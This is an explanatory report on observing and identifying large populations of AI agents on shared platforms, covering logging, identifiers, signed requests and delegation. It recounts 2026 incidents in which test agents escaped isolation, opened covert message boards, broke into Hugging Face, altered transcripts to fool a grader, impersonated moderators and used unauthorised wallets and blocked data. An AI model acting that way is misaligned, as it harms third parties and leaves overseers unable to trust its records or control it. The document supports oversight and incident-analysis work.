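# Observability for large populations of interacting AI agents on open platforms

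## Agents on shared platforms, and who can see what they do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, services or other agents, with little human direction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because agents also act on the world outside the conversation, for instance by buying a ticket on a flight-booking site. It also distinguishes agents from ordinary software because they can work from loose instructions.

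Many companies and individuals now run agents on the same marketplaces, social networks and code repositories. Observability is how well outsiders can work out what a system did, and why, from the records it leaves. For one agent inside one company, this depends mostly on good record-keeping, but for a large population on shared sites it also depends on who holds which records, because the agents work for different people and no single organisation handles all of their traffic.

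### The basic terms

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks her agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon for under £600. The agent reads her calendar, searches a flight site, and starts a second agent to compare rooms on a hotel marketplace. The first agent then pays through a payment company and emails her the itinerary.

The woman is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deployer is the company that runs the agent and offers it to her. A firm that runs an agent for its own use is also a deployer. The second agent is a sub-agent, one that another agent starts to do part of its own task. The flight site and the hotel marketplace are platforms, which are shared services where agents of many deployers act. They and similar sites form an open ecosystem, a set of platforms that agents can join and that no single operator controls as a whole.

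Logging, monitoring and auditing are easy to confuse. Logging means recording events, which are single acts such as a search, a message or a payment. Monitoring means checking activity as it happens, or soon after, in order to flag or stop it. In the trip example, a rule that holds any payment above £600 until the woman approves it is monitoring. An audit is a later examination by someone other than the people who run the system. If travellers complain for months about non-refundable rooms, an outside examiner might compare the deployer's records with the marketplace's and test whether the payment rule ever worked.

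Observability is a property of the whole system. For example, if an agent books a non-refundable hotel room, observability is high if an examiner can establish why it chose that room. The deployer may log every payment and still leave the examiner unable to establish this, because nobody kept the messages between the agent and its sub-agent.

Usage in the field varies a little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" in a sense close to observability, defining it as the degree to which an overseer can tell, from actions, outputs and other evidence, what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. The Institute's May 2026 report uses "audit" to mean the examination of models before deployment, which is narrower than the sense used here. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that the range of what evaluators can reliably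 infer about an agent's behaviour is narrowing as transcripts lengthen. One evaluation they analysed produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Those evaluators had the complete transcript, which nobody has on a shared platform.

### Who sees what

The deployer can see the most because its computers run the agent, so the user's instructions, the agent's requests and the replies from outside services all pass through them. A platform operator sees only the requests that reach its service. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) mapped this supply chain, and the table below adds model providers and outside researchers. Chan and colleagues count a company that serves a language model to other builders as a deployer, but the table lists it separately because the company that provides the model is often not the one that serves the customer.

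| Party | What it can normally see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Instructions, the reasoning text the model writes, every request and reply | What the other side did with a request, and why |
| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model | Who the principal is; actions whose results never return to the model |
| Platform operator | Requests to its own service and the account behind them | Instructions, reasoning, and what the agent did elsewhere |
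| Compute provider | How much hardware a customer uses, and when | What the work is about |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, public tool listings, data that companies release | Almost everything else |

Limited evidence is available for the bottom row. The AI Security Institute studied what agents do by analysing 177,000 of the tools that people had built for them. These tools show what agents are able to do, but they don't provide a record of what a given agent did.

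Even the deployer, in the top row, may not keep what passes through its machines, and business customers often pay for it not to. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, some cloud companies offered language models without logging, subject to automatic checks for abuse, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Meta is going further with Muse, its personal agent for consumers. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said a coming "Muse Confidential VM" would prevent even Meta from viewing users' content. That would protect the privacy of the woman in Leeds, but anyone who later needed to reconstruct her trip would lack the fullest record of it.

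If the hotel also has an agent, from a different deployer, the two agents might agree on a room with free cancellation "until Friday". The traveller's agent takes this to include Friday, but the hotel's agent takes it to end when Friday begins. The traveller cancels on Friday morning and loses her money. Each deployer's records show that its agent acted sensibly on its own reading of the terms. The marketplace has the message, which fits both readings, but no copy of either agent's reasoning. Only someone with all three sets of records could find the fault.

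In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat partial visibility as normal when agents from different companies interact. Each organisation's logs, identity systems and monitoring stop at its own boundary, and nothing joins them by default. Where companies share a rulebook, as sellers on one marketplace do, the rulebook can require them to pool records. In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, no authority can impose that requirement, and an agent may not know whether its counterpart is a machine. So no party sees the whole interaction between agents of two deployers, and no party can change that by being more diligent on its own.

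### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In January 2024, when agents still failed at simple tasks, Chan and colleagues proposed the framework that most later work builds on. They asked what information a society would need to govern agents once agents became useful. They called this visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They also assessed three kinds of measures for obtaining it.

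An agent identifier is a label attached to an action that shows that an agent performed it, or which agent did. It can be as simple as an extra line in a request to a website. A fuller version gives each running agent its own number and links the number to an "agent card", which might list the agent's deployer, its user, the tools it can access and the results of safety tests on the underlying model. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who hears that an agent is running a financial scam. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

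In real-time monitoring, the deployer or the service the agent is using automatically checks activity as it occurs. Because the checks must decide immediately what to flag, they work best for clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on using certain tools or leaking sensitive data. They don't require storing the activity. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that filters out harmful messages without archiving everyone's chats. They also propose monitoring across agents, because some conduct is a problem only in combination. One seller's agent raising its price is unremarkable, but many sellers' prices moving together may point to collusion.

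Activity logs are records of some of an agent's inputs and outputs, kept by the deployer, the platform or both. Investigators can use them to trace a harm to its source and to find behaviour that nobody had thought to prohibit. Some logs would have to be kept long after the agent has stopped running. For example, an agent that screens job applicants may do damage that becomes apparent only across many companies and several years. Longer and more detailed logs cost more and expose more about the people the agents serve.

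Chan and colleagues presented these measures as options, without calling for immediate adoption, and said that collection should grow with the risk of the activity. The more serious limit is the measures' heavy reliance on deployers. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary from the research centre where several of the authors worked, explains that deployers are a convenient place to act because they tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs. A second reason in 2024 was that the most capable models were available only through such companies.

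That second reason has weakened. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenClaw, a free agent framework released in January 2026, lets individuals set up and run general-purpose agents themselves. Chan and colleagues had foreseen that users might bypass deployers. As fallbacks, they suggested that compute providers could look for very large deployments and platforms could refuse agents without an identifier. An agent can get around a refusal by using the ordinary web page as a human would, so platforms also need a way to distinguish agents from human visitors.

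### How many agents there are

Company announcements suggest that the population of agents is already large. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200.

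Not every account represents an active agent. Zuckerberg said that a quarter of adopters used Muse daily, or roughly 2.5 million people. Internal figures from a few weeks after the launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, show that just over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week.

Counts taken at the websites agents visit are lower. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, measured 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days and classed 0.2% of them as agents browsing for a person. Simpler bots made up 44%; without them, the agents' share rises to about 1 in 300. Packer sells a service that detects agents, and a low figure doesn't help the business, which is some reason to believe it. The figure may still be too low, because a detector will miss agents that pass for people, and a count of website visitors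 leaves out work that an agent does through a direct connection to someone's email or bank.

DataDome, another detection company, recorded a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Agents seem to number in the millions but still make up a small part of the web. They probably make up a much larger part of the places that suit them. In October, 85% of the agent requests recorded by the security company HUMAN went to product and search pages (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*).

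### Why a population needs more than many single monitors

Reid and colleagues argue that putting a good monitor on each of a million agents would still miss a class of failures, because some failures arise from interactions between agents and cannot be broken down into failures by individual agents.

Feedback is the clearest example. In a scenario from Reid and colleagues, a large number of household agents shop for the lowest tariff among a few energy suppliers. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a mass of agents switches to it within minutes. Overwhelmed by demand, the supplier raises its price, and the agents move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. Every agent did what its principal wanted, and a monitor that examined each switch separately would have found no problem with any of them. Something similar has already happened with simpler programs. Trading algorithms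 contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares.

Sub-agents pose a more basic problem because they make it unclear what to monitor. One traveller's agent with five sub-agents may look like six unrelated visitors to the hotel marketplace. An agent can easily create copies of itself, and anyone who wants to stop it must stop the copies too. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

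Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistake, possibly at the same moment, whereas a firm's employees make different ones. In HUMAN's October data, Muse sent 59% of the agent requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. On a marketplace with that mix, a single weakness in Muse could affect more than half of all agent requests. Each affected company might notice only a small oddity of its own, as can happen when attackers plant instructions for agents in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This concentration also helps oversight, because the records of two companies would cover nearly nine-tenths of those requests, but it would not expose a weakness common to many small deployers that rent the same model without disclosing it.

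The urgency of these problems is debatable. Reid and colleagues spoke to companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Agents mostly met by accident, in shared documents, calendars and code. Much of the evidence for failures between language-model agents comes from simulations. But companies are now building these connections. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents, and Meta's finance chief expects the market to move away from agents that browse sites like humans.

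In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues compare training individual agents to giving drivers lessons. Lessons help, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras, which are not part of any car.

### An example platform

The sections that follow need numbers to work with, and an invented marketplace supplies them. On a typical day it has 1 million active agents from many deployers, which is fewer than half the people who use Muse daily on Zuckerberg's figures. Each agent produces 200 events a day, counting every search, message, tool call and payment. Both figures are round assumptions. They give

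1,000,000 agents × 200 events = 200 million events a day,

or about 2,300 every second. A person who read one event every ten seconds through an eight-hour day would get through 2,880 of them, so reading everything would take a staff of some 69,000. Yet if only one event in a million were harmful, there would still be 200 harmful events every day.

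## Deciding what must be visible: two incidents of 2026

A platform with many agents produces more events than any staff can read, so the people who design its records need to decide first what an investigator should be able to find out from them. Two incidents from 2026 help with that decision, because outsiders investigated both and described what they could not establish. In both, agents run by OpenAI communicated through channels the company had not meant them to have. Most of the evidence about the first incident was inside OpenAI, while the evidence about the second was on a public website.

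OpenAI was training or testing these agents, so none of them worked for a customer. That makes the incidents simpler than most of what could go wrong on a marketplace, where agents would belong to many deployers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two reports on the attack came out on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, produced its report with the safety group Redwood Research.

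The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for it and meant each to work alone, without internet access. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got around the isolation and set up a message board on a server that they all used to fetch software. About 1,200 agents joined the board, and they sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

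The trouble had started two months earlier, as OpenAI's own timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
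| 4–7 July | Agent activity knocks out the server; responders find that agents had gained administrator access and rebuild it; testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident; OpenAI gets in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
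| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20–21 July | The two companies compare evidence; OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in. Staff responding to the June alert found the message board two weeks before the attack. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know in early July that the board existed, or that communication between agents mattered. The company accepts that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. The June alert concerned a scan of the internal network. To judge how serious it was, the on-call staff would also have needed to know how many agents were using the board and what they were discussing.

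On 17 July, neither company could establish much alone. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI, whose agents had done it, was asking questions as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. The match came from comparing the two companies' records, which Reid and colleagues observed are not linked by default.

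OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs. The monitoring software checks the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI had previously used it mainly on coding agents that its own staff used. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

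OpenAI reports that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents often said explicitly what they were doing, but a detector designed after an incident can be expected to catch that incident. The change of default may matter more, since work should now pause unless somebody can show that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it.

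### How outsiders reconstructed the attack

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent.

This was far more than the three investigators could read. At ten seconds a message, the board alone would have taken one person about 24 eight-hour days, and every transcript was extremely long. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate they used about $400,000 of free credits for running AI models. The AI classifier that sorted the messages was particularly bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories.

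The data also had gaps. The agents had used several smaller boards, and the investigators' datasets missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on the third visit, after the investigators pointed out what was missing. Even with these transcripts, METR could not explain why many agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

Names also confused the investigators, who at first took "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it usually referred to a single agent. While active, that agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

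Some transcripts were also inaccurate. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and many looked for ways to change what it would see. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. In the cases that Redwood Research and METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not a human reader. This still went further than earlier cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of 44 episodes in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, includes none in which an agent effectively erased evidence from its logs.

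OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR had not read OpenAI's report before publication, so its own report does not address the disagreement. Both reports could be right if the monitors' logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Either way, an investigator should not depend on a transcript the agent might have influenced. A separate record kept by a system the agent cannot reach would provide a check, as would logs built to reveal any alteration.

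METR's findings depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

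### The message board on DseWiki

The second incident took place on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the past decade. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident from the wiki's public edit history in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

OpenAI had given the agents a timed exercise in looking up facts on the web. They were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to it. On 24 May they began posting useful links on DseWiki, and later used it to exchange answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. Simon Willison, who turned the researchers' data into a searchable database, counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. That is an average of more than one a minute, on a site that had averaged two a year. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from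 a few edits in early July.

A moderator noticed the problem early, without special tools, and was removing pages by 2 June, nine days after the first post. The agents eventually responded by making backup pages. The moderator could do little more than delete pages. The agents had chosen their own names, and their network addresses belonged largely to a cloud service that anyone can rent, so the moderator could not tell from either whom to contact.

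The public learned of the incident on 4 September, 103 days after the first post, because volunteers had gone looking for signs of unauthorised agents. The Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) described how the researchers connected the edits to OpenAI. About half of the agents had names that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly afterwards. Each clue alone would have been weak evidence. OpenAI confirmed the connection the next day in a statement about what "our agents" had done, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced in full.

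Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. Von Arx and colleagues suspect that OpenAI discovered the board in June, since addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped. In its statement, OpenAI explained that it had regarded the incident as similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed.

The edit history did not show how many agents were involved. Reuters counted over 15,000 edits on DseWiki, and the researchers found about 18,000 posts in all. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents behind them used 3,700 distinct names. But one agent can use several names, several agents can share one, and some of these agents impersonated the site's moderators. Some deleted pages were unrecoverable because the wiki doesn't save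 the shortest edits. The researchers also had no access to the agents' reasoning and could not tell whether the exercise was part of training or testing.

METR and Redwood Research could answer questions of that sort about the Hugging Face attack. They found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, and that the agents recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task and unethical. Nothing on Hugging Face's servers could have revealed that. But METR needed an invitation, whereas anyone could download the DseWiki data and check the researchers' work.

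### How much went unnoticed

The two investigations did not establish how common such behaviour was. Within days of the DseWiki report, other researchers were searching the web for similar traces. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that they had found more than ten further sites.

OpenAI had meanwhile been reviewing the logs of millions of its past runs, according to its technical report. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October its public list had grown to 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, months before the company found them or made them public (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

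In one of these incidents, on 26 June, an agent paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In its reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The automatic grader assessing its work did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct.

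In both incidents, the logs already contained the evidence in plain language, but nobody had acted on it. Records make conduct visible only if someone searches them. The list is a poor guide to the true number of incidents because it kept growing as people looked further, and it covers only one company's agents.

### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published a year before these incidents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) listed possible causes of an incident and worked out what information would test each one. They concluded that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and provide it to investigators on request.

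Logs alone would not have been enough for the Hugging Face investigation. The agents wrote at length about a check that would disqualify them if they obtained an answer improperly. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented that check. A reader with only the transcripts could easily have mistaken the agents' belief for a fact about the test, so the investigators also needed to know how the test worked.

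Information about tools also mattered. The makers of the software server had not designed it to keep users' activity separate, which is how the agents noticed one another. Before July, OpenAI had also given many agents the same login for the server, so the login alone could not show which agent had made a request.

Ezell and colleagues give another example, in which an agent with remote access to its user's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. An investigator would want to know both which commands the agent sent and what its access allowed it to do.

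The proposal works best when investigators already know whom to ask. The DseWiki moderator did not know this and had no transcripts, system documentation or tool information to consult. On an open platform, investigators have to identify the deployer before they can request its records.

### The questions and the records

An investigator of either incident would have needed to know who acted, for whom, with whom, under what permission, with what effect, and how widespread the conduct was. To answer "for whom", the record has to include the task and where it came from, as well as the principal. In the Hugging Face case, every agent was working for OpenAI, but hundreds of them spent their time on a joint project that OpenAI had not requested, and many took assignments from other agents.

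Permission is also difficult to establish, because the rules can differ between agents. OpenAI let some of its research agents use the internet but not others, so a log entry showing an agent online was not in itself evidence of a breach. A reviewer also needed to know which rules applied to that agent at the time.

How quickly responders need an answer depends on how they will use it. In July the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. To interrupt an attack like that, responders need the basic facts within about an hour, which is also the total of OpenAI's two 30-minute limits. Explaining the attack afterwards can take weeks. The times below are rough estimates that assume an attack of similar speed, and a slower harm would allow more time.

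| Question | Record needed | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | An identifier for each agent that the agent cannot choose or change, linked to its deployer | Minutes, so that someone can stop the right agent |
| For whom? | The deployer's record of the principal, the task and any work taken on from other agents | Within an hour for the task; days for the principal's identity |
| With whom? | Messages between agents, and logs of every shared service where they can leave one | Within an hour |
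| Under what permission? | The tools, logins and limits that applied to the agent at the time | Minutes, to judge whether an alert is real |
| With what effect? | The affected platform's logs, matched with the deployer's | Hours to contain the damage; weeks for a full account |
| How widespread? | Searchable past records from many deployers and platforms | A day for a first estimate; weeks for a reliable one |

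## Identifying agents and the people responsible for them

Websites commonly rely on names and network addresses to identify visiting programs, but the ones DseWiki's moderator could see did not lead to OpenAI. A program states its own name in a line called the User-Agent, which any other program can copy. Addresses are harder to fake, but Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a cloud company owns the address while its customer runs the agent, so a list of addresses does little to show who sent a request.

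A good agent identifier is hard to fake and can be traced to someone responsible for the agent. Its designers have to decide what it identifies, which of the agent's actions include it, who can read it and how long it lasts.

### Choices in an identifier scheme

An identifier can name the model, the deployer, the running instance or the principal. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues define an instance as an agent set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. They compare an instance's identifier to the process ID that an operating system gives each running program.

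| What it names | What it makes possible | What it exposes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Finding all agents that share a newly discovered weakness | Reveals the deployer's supplier, but not who runs the agent |
| Deployer | Contacting, limiting or blocking the company that runs the agent | Treats all that company's customers alike |
| Running instance | Stopping one agent and collecting its acts into one history | Lets sites that see the same label connect the agent's activity |
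| Principal | Holding a person or organisation to a contract | Ties searches and purchases to a name |

A deployer's name alone is often not enough to let a platform block a single agent. Suppose Meta's Muse accounted for 59% of the million agents on the example marketplace, matching its share of agent requests in HUMAN's October data. A platform that could identify only deployers would have to block all 590,000 of those agents to stop one.

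Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that a site can see the agent but no longer the user. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites. Its customers can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). A hash is a scrambled code computed from another value, so a site can recognise the account without learning whose it is. If every site received the same code for the woman in Leeds, they could combine their records of her. Giving each site a different code would prevent this, but an investigator would then need the deployer's help to connect her agent's actions on two sites.

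Putting the identifier on every request lets an investigator trace the steps an agent took before a harmful act. It also leaves a record, tied to that identifier, of every page the agent read for its principal. A platform could instead require the identifier only on actions that change something, such as payments and posts. That rule would have covered the DseWiki edits, but it would not cover an agent that only copied data from pages it read.

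Not everyone who sees an agent's label needs to know who is responsible for the agent. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person or company, and Chan and colleagues compare it to licence plates and vehicle registries. The link could be available only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action, or a trusted intermediary could hold it.

Short-lived labels make tracking harder, but some harms take years to emerge, as with the agent that screens job applicants. A deployer can change the public label often and still keep old labels traceable by maintaining a private table that connects them to new ones. Investigators then depend on the deployer to keep the table and hand it over.

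### How a signed request works

The most developed scheme is Web Bot Auth, which uses cryptographic signatures to show where a request came from. If the trip agent's deployer used it, a hotel search would go as follows.

1. The deployer generates two linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but cannot make them. The deployer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
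2. The agent prepares its request to the hotel marketplace. Its software signs parts of the request with the private key, including at least the marketplace's address and the location of the directory. It attaches the signature, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The marketplace reads the directory's location from the request and downloads the public keys, or uses a copy it saved earlier. The fingerprint shows which key to use.
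4. The marketplace checks the signature. If the check succeeds, it logs the directory's location beside the request. If it cannot obtain the key, it should record the request as "unverified" and not as "invalid", because an outage at the deployer's website isn't evidence of fraud.
5. The directory's location includes the deployer's domain, so the marketplace knows which domain to limit, block or investigate. A further proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add a description of the signer's identity, its purpose and the request rates to expect from it.

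A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that directory signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A scammer can register a domain, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain when platforms block the old one. The protocol suits honest deployers who want sites to recognise them.

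The signature may also cover less than an investigator needs. If it covers only the marketplace's address and the directory's location, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same marketplace until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. To tie the agent to a particular booking, the signature must also cover the page and the contents of the booking form, but both are optional.

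A related weakness is that the private key can be stolen. The deployer can remove the matching public key from its directory, but platforms will keep accepting that key until they refresh their saved copies. The draft's sample directory allows them to keep a copy for a day.

Checking signatures also takes computing time. The example marketplace would have to check 200 million a day if it verified every event separately. Meunier and Major also allow a platform to check one signature and issue a temporary pass for the rest of the visit. If each agent visited once a day, this would reduce the checks to 1 million a day, but anyone who stole a pass could use it.

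A signature may not distinguish one agent from another. Meunier and Major advise deployers not to share a key between unrelated agents, but they also warn against giving each human user a key, because sites could use it to track that person. If a deployer signs for a million customers with one key, platforms have the same difficulty telling agents apart as when OpenAI gave many agents the same login. The signer also may not be the deployer. For the "signed agents" in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the hosting or remote browsing platform signs the requests, so the signature may identify a company that only rents out browsers.

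Web Bot Auth is also the name of a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft by Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, became a working-group document on 1 September 2026. They intend it to become a standard, but it is still a work in progress, and this version expires in March 2027. The group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) also included a draft on anonymous authentication.

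Some companies already use signatures. According to the detection company DataDome, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. Muse accounts for a large share of agent traffic, so the scheme's usefulness will depend heavily on whether Meta signs the rest.

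### From a person to a sub-agent

A deployer's signature doesn't show what a user allowed their agent to do. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a platform should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action.

Suppose she authorises her agent to spend up to £600 on the Lisbon trip. The agent starts a sub-agent and authorises it to book a hotel room for up to £250. If the sub-agent tries to book a room for £400, the marketplace should refuse, even though the price is within her £600 limit. An early proposal, IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), makes this a rule that each step should only be able to narrow authority. The marketplace would need to see both permissions and check the booking against each.

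The record of delegation can be lost at the first handover. The simplest way for the agent to give its sub-agent access is to pass on its own bearer token, a digital pass that works for whoever holds it. Such tokens usually list a fixed set of permissions, so the marketplace checks the £400 room against the agent's £600 limit and accepts the booking. Its log records only one agent and doesn't show that the sub-agent exceeded its instructions.

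Many companies lose track of who is responsible for an agent's request before it leaves their own systems. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 43% of organisations used shared accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Some 68% could not reliably distinguish agents from people in their logs. These percentages are rough because the note draws on surveys that were sponsored by security vendors and used different methods.

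Another gap arises between organisations. The hotel marketplace has to judge a permission that the deployer issued, usually with no prior agreement between them on what such permissions look like or whom to trust. Some services along the way may also use older methods of access, such as cookies or API keys, which are passwords for software. In May 2026 the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked an IETF mailing list for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps depend on these methods. A cookie shows that someone logged in earlier, but not that a person later handed the session to an agent.

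Web Bot Auth doesn't close these gaps, because Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification. They describe a case in which a user's agent works through a remote browser and both sign the request. The platform can establish that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Standards work on the whole chain is at an earlier stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed in May that the IETF hold a session on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but a session with the same name took place at its later meeting in San Francisco. One aim is to carry a trace across organisations, which depends on how each organisation records events.

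### Agents that do not declare themselves

Most agents have no verified identifier. Arkose Labs reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate in the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. According to Stojan, Arkose Labs judged 77.4% of all agent sessions legitimate, compared with 7.9% of known-bot sessions.

At these rates, 774 of every 1,000 agent sessions are legitimate, and about 18 of those carry a verified disclosure. A platform that admitted only verified agents would turn away about 756 legitimate sessions. In 2024 Chan and colleagues suggested that platforms could refuse agents without an identifier, but at today's rates few platforms could accept losing that much legitimate traffic.

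Arkose sells detection, so it benefits if businesses worry about unidentified agents. It also used its own software to classify which sessions belonged to agents and which were legitimate. But the count excludes any agent that Arkose mistook for a person, and most of those would also be undeclared. The exact figure deserves little weight, but DataDome's finding about Muse also suggests that signed requests are still uncommon.

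Some undeclared agents are hard to detect because they work inside their users' own browsers. An agent that runs on a deployer's computers has to connect from there, and the deployer can sign its requests. An agent that operates a customer's own browser or phone uses the session the customer has already opened. The service may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the customer, according to *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses (Loosemore, 2026). Unusual speed or regularity might reveal the agent, but neither would show whether the customer had asked it to take an action such as cancelling a contract. Loosemore concludes that a valid session is evidence of control over an account, but not that a human performed the action.

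Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn platforms not to infer from a missing signature that the sender is human, automated or evasive.

### Why counting accounts is not counting agents

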